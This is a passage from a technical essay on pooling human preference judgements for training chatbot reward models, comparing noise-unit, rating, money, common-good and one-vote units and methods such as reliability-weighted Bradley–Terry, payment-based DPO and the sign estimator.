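This works only if the raters share the same gaps, not just the same rankings. Tom's choices would be exactly the same if his noise matched Mira's but his gaps were all half as large as hers. That would be odd to suppose about the ages of faces but natural about replies to a grieving user, where the estimated "noise" may partly measure how little someone cares.

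Letting rewards differ between people can make the unit arbitrary again. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) gives each group of raters with similar values its own temperature, but its reward scores also depend on the group, so with a flexible enough reward function, each group's unit is arbitrary.

### How much the correction helps

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. It put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed easy questions, which may be why the improvement was so small. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the method scored 69.59% and Bradley–Terry 68.04%, but an older model, Crowd-BT, did best with 70.02%. Crowd-BT assumes that each worker has a fixed probability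 of reporting the opposite of what a Bradley–Terry rater would choose.

The advantage was much larger when the workforce included artificial workers who clicked at random, always chose the same side, or deliberately answered wrongly. Even when these workers made up 44% of the workforce, methods that estimated reliability still performed well, while plain Bradley–Terry got substantially worse. In simulations without hostile workers, estimating reliability helped less when there were few comparisons to estimate it from.

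These tests all have a right answer, such as a person's actual age, so consistent workers should count for more. Suppose an expert spots the flawed proof 95% of the time, and three other raters each spot it 65% of the time. When the expert disagrees with all three, the expert is right about 75% of the time. Weighting the four votes by each rater's log-odds of being right gives the right answer 95% of the time, while a simple majority vote, with ties decided by a coin, gives it 82% of the time.

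### When hesitant raters want something else

Now apply the same weights to Hana and Lev, who care equally but disagree about whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle. Suppose they agree about most other things, and a model has correctly learned from those comparisons that their noise scales are 0.5 and 2. When it fits one reward gap to the contested comparison, each person's influence is proportional to

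(1/s) · (σ(d/s) − 1/2)

At a utility gap of 1, ordinary pooling needs 3.11 people like Lev to offset Hana, but here it takes 12.4. Lev's noise reduces his influence twice, because he picks the gentle reply less reliably and the model also gives each of his picks less weight. For small gaps, his influence is roughly proportional to d/s² instead of d/s. Dividing by the square of the noise is the right way to average several noisy measurements of one quantity, but Lev's and Hana's choices measure different preferences.

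Models that allow negative trust can count a dissenter's choices in reverse. In simulations by Hosseini and colleagues with three reliable experts and one who systematically preferred the worse option, their method learned the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three hostile ones, it learned the reverse every time. They describe this as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

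Even a majority may not set the model's initial direction if its members hesitate. The method starts by giving every rater equal trust, so the pooled choices set that direction. Suppose Hana disagrees with two people like Lev in the same way on every question. About 54.5% of the three raters' choices would favour Hana's side, although she is outnumbered. The model would tend to start on her side, learn negative trust for the other two, and then treat their votes for gentle replies as evidence for blunt ones.

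Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a similar correction to single comparisons. Their method gives each recorded choice a weight, where 1 means accepting the choice, 1/2 means ignoring it and 0 means reversing it. The weight stays at 1 when the fitted model predicts the recorded choice and falls when the model strongly predicts the opposite. This worked well when they had flipped 10% to 30% of the labels themselves. But a sincere minority opinion also goes against the model's prediction, and a single choice isn't enough to distinguish it from a mistake. Quality checks can also discount minority opinions before training begins. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that standard measures of agreement between annotators improve when a developer removes the ones who disagree.

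A developer could instead use the noise estimates to help hesitant people. Lev's decisiveness on the contested question is 0.5, and multiplying it by his noise scale of 2 gives a utility gap of 1, the same as Hana's. This correction works only if his noise is the same on contested and uncontested questions. He and Hana must also care equally about the uncontested questions, because the model estimates their relative noise from those answers. If those questions were about spelling, the developer would have to assume that good spelling is worth the same to both people.

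### What each unit treats as equal

The table shows how Hana and Lev might compare in five units. The ratings, payments and waiting times are invented.

| Unit | What counts the same for everyone | Hana, for blunt | Lev, for gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise unit | One unit of a person's own choice noise | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rating point | One step on the rating form | 2 points | 3 points |
| Money | One dollar | $2 | $1 |
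| Common good | One minute less waiting | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Vote | Getting the response one prefers | 1 | 1 |

Ratings are the easiest to collect, but a rating point has no fixed meaning. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. People also use the scale differently, so someone who uses all of it will have larger gaps between ratings than someone who stays near the middle. A developer could stretch everyone's ratings to cover the same range, but then a person who finds all the responses about equally good would count as much as one who finds some of them harmful.

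### Money

Whitfill and Slocum prefer money because $5 is five times $1. They asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, for over 25,000 pairs. Labelers said this took 6% to 10% longer than picking the better response. The amounts usually made sense. For example, a proper answer about data structures was worth 6.34 more than an error message, while a more formal explanation of the nuclear family was worth only 0.13 more than a casual one.

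They then trained chatbots to match these amounts with a variant of DPO. In one test, two versions of a chatbot differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could judge which version was better overall. The payment method matched the labeler's choice in 90% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83%. In a full training run, the payment method did better where responses differed in substance and worse where they differed in style, as expected if people pay little for style. This is decent evidence that stated payments contain information about strength of preference that single choices lack, although nobody had to pay.

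Measuring utility in money also removes choice noise from the unit. A person's willingness to pay for something is its effect on her utility divided by the effect of a dollar of cost, and the noise scale cancels out of this ratio, as it did in the two travel surveys.

But the ratio also depends on how much she minds spending money. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) includes a model in which income affects only people's sensitivity to cost. Suppose an hour's delay is equally bad for two travellers, but one earns twice as much and minds each dollar half as much. The richer traveller will pay twice as much to avoid the delay, so adding up payments would give his hour twice the weight. For the same reason, the students who most need information about Pell Grants may be able to offer the least for it.

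Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility rises in proportion to money and suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this by proving that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant doesn't change that person's preferences. This is enough for their purpose because they treat the labels as information about a single preference, the developer's. If the labelers want different things, though, dividing each person's amounts by a different number can change which labelers get their way. The unit is then the typical spread of each person's own amounts instead of a dollar.

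### A common good

Money isn't the only possible yardstick. Hess notes that any attribute can replace cost in the ratio, so we could ask how many minutes people would wait for the response they prefer. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out when such a yardstick gives different people's utilities a common unit. Let φₜ(x) be the situation x with t units of some good added. The good is a common unit if

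uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, every situation x and every feasible amount t. An extra unit must therefore add exactly 1 to everyone's utility, whatever else they have.

For example, let b be how blunt a chatbot is, from 0 to 1, and m the number of minutes it saves each user. Suppose Hana's utility is 5b + m and Lev's is −10b + m. Each minute saved adds 1 to both utilities, so they share a unit. Raising b from 0 to 1 is as good for Hana as saving 5 minutes and as bad for Lev as losing 10, so the sum of their utilities is higher when the chatbot is gentle.

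If the developer could change only the bluntness, there would be no common unit, because no change would make both people better off. Caradonna and Raines give a general test, which applies under a mild regularity condition. Each person has a list of the rates at which their utility rises with each feature of the situation. A common unit exists if, in every situation, no weighted sum of these lists is zero in every entry, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. With bluntness and minutes, the lists are (5, 1) and (−10, 1), so the second entry of any such sum is 1, never zero. With bluntness alone, the rates are 5 and −10, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give zero.

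Even utilities measured in money can lack a common unit. Caradonna and Raines describe three households that buy two goods in different proportions, one with twice the income of the others. A planner must tax one of the goods, and either tax would raise the same revenue. Economists often convert each household's utility into the amount of money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. Adding up these amounts gives a loss of about 1.55 from taxing the first good and 1.31 from taxing the second, so the planner would tax the second. But these money measures share no common unit. The utilities do have a common unit if they are measured in proportional increases in everything a household consumes. The losses are then about 0.65 and 0.88, so the planner would tax the first good. The money measures give the richer household, which spends 80% of its budget on the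 first good, at least two and a half times the weight of either of the others.

Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's utilities share a unit, a planner who compares people only in that unit and meets Kenneth Arrow's other conditions for social choice must add the utilities up. They don't claim that the unit measures how people feel. A minute may be worth more to Lev at the end of a long shift than to Hana, but the formula gives it a value of 1 for both. There may also be several common units that give different results. If an extra dollar also has a constant value for each person, dollars are as valid a unit as minutes, and in the table above Hana wins in dollars while Lev wins in minutes. Choosing between them requires a further argument about what should count equally.

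### One vote each and the sign estimator

Giving each person one vote avoids measuring strength of preference, but it also ignores how much people have at stake. One comparison per person isn't enough to determine someone's vote, because hesitant people like Lev often pick the response they like less. A developer would need enough answers from each person to work out which response that person prefers.

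Aouad and colleagues show that majority choices can sometimes show which response has the higher average utility. Their *sign estimator* looks for the scores that rank the chosen response higher in as many recorded comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the reward gap. The number of comparisons ranked correctly changes in jumps and is hard to optimise, so they replace it with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

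The method relies on people's utility gaps being spread symmetrically around the average. If the average gap between A and B is zero, then for every person who prefers A by 3, another prefers B by 3. Their probabilities of choosing A add up to 1, so the pooled win rate is 50%. Raising everyone's gap by the same amount makes everyone more likely to choose A, so A wins more than half the time exactly when its average utility is higher. For example, if half the raters have a gap of 4 and half have a gap of −2, the average is 1 and A wins 55% of the time.

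(Aouad and colleagues state the assumption for each response separately, which isn't quite enough. Three equal groups could depart from the average by −1, 0 and 1 for A, and by 0, 1 and −1 for B. Both sets are symmetric, but the differences between them are −1, −1 and 2. If the two averages are equal, A wins only 47% of the time.)

The assumption fails in the earlier example where 70% of people prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 9. On average, people prefer B by 2, but A wins 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator chooses A, as ordinary training does.

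In a simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the sign estimator, an alternative loss function, cut disagreement with the average person from 12% to 8% of pairs, even though the simulated people's tastes were not symmetric. It also reduced the angle between the learned weights and the average person's weights from 63° with standard training to 41°, where 90° would mean no relation. That angle is still large for 8% disagreement, so most pairs probably differ in features whose weights the estimator learned fairly well. Sorting people into two groups and fitting a reward function to each also beat standard training, but the sign estimator did better without knowing who had made which choice. It may need a lot of data, because the error bound that Aouad and colleagues prove shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

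The average in this experiment is still in noise units. For Hana and three people like Lev, the average is (2 − 3 × 0.5)/4, or 0.125 in favour of the blunt reply, although the gentle reply has the higher total utility on the common scale.

The symmetry argument can still work when people's noise differs, provided that noise is unrelated to what they want. If people's utility gaps at each noise scale are symmetric around the whole population's average gap, most choices at each scale, and therefore most choices overall, will favour the response with the higher average utility on the common scale. The argument fails for Hana and Lev because the consistent rater wants one thing and the hesitant ones want another. Real raters can differ in this way, as in the PluriHarms data, where the more consistent half judged requests to be more harmful.
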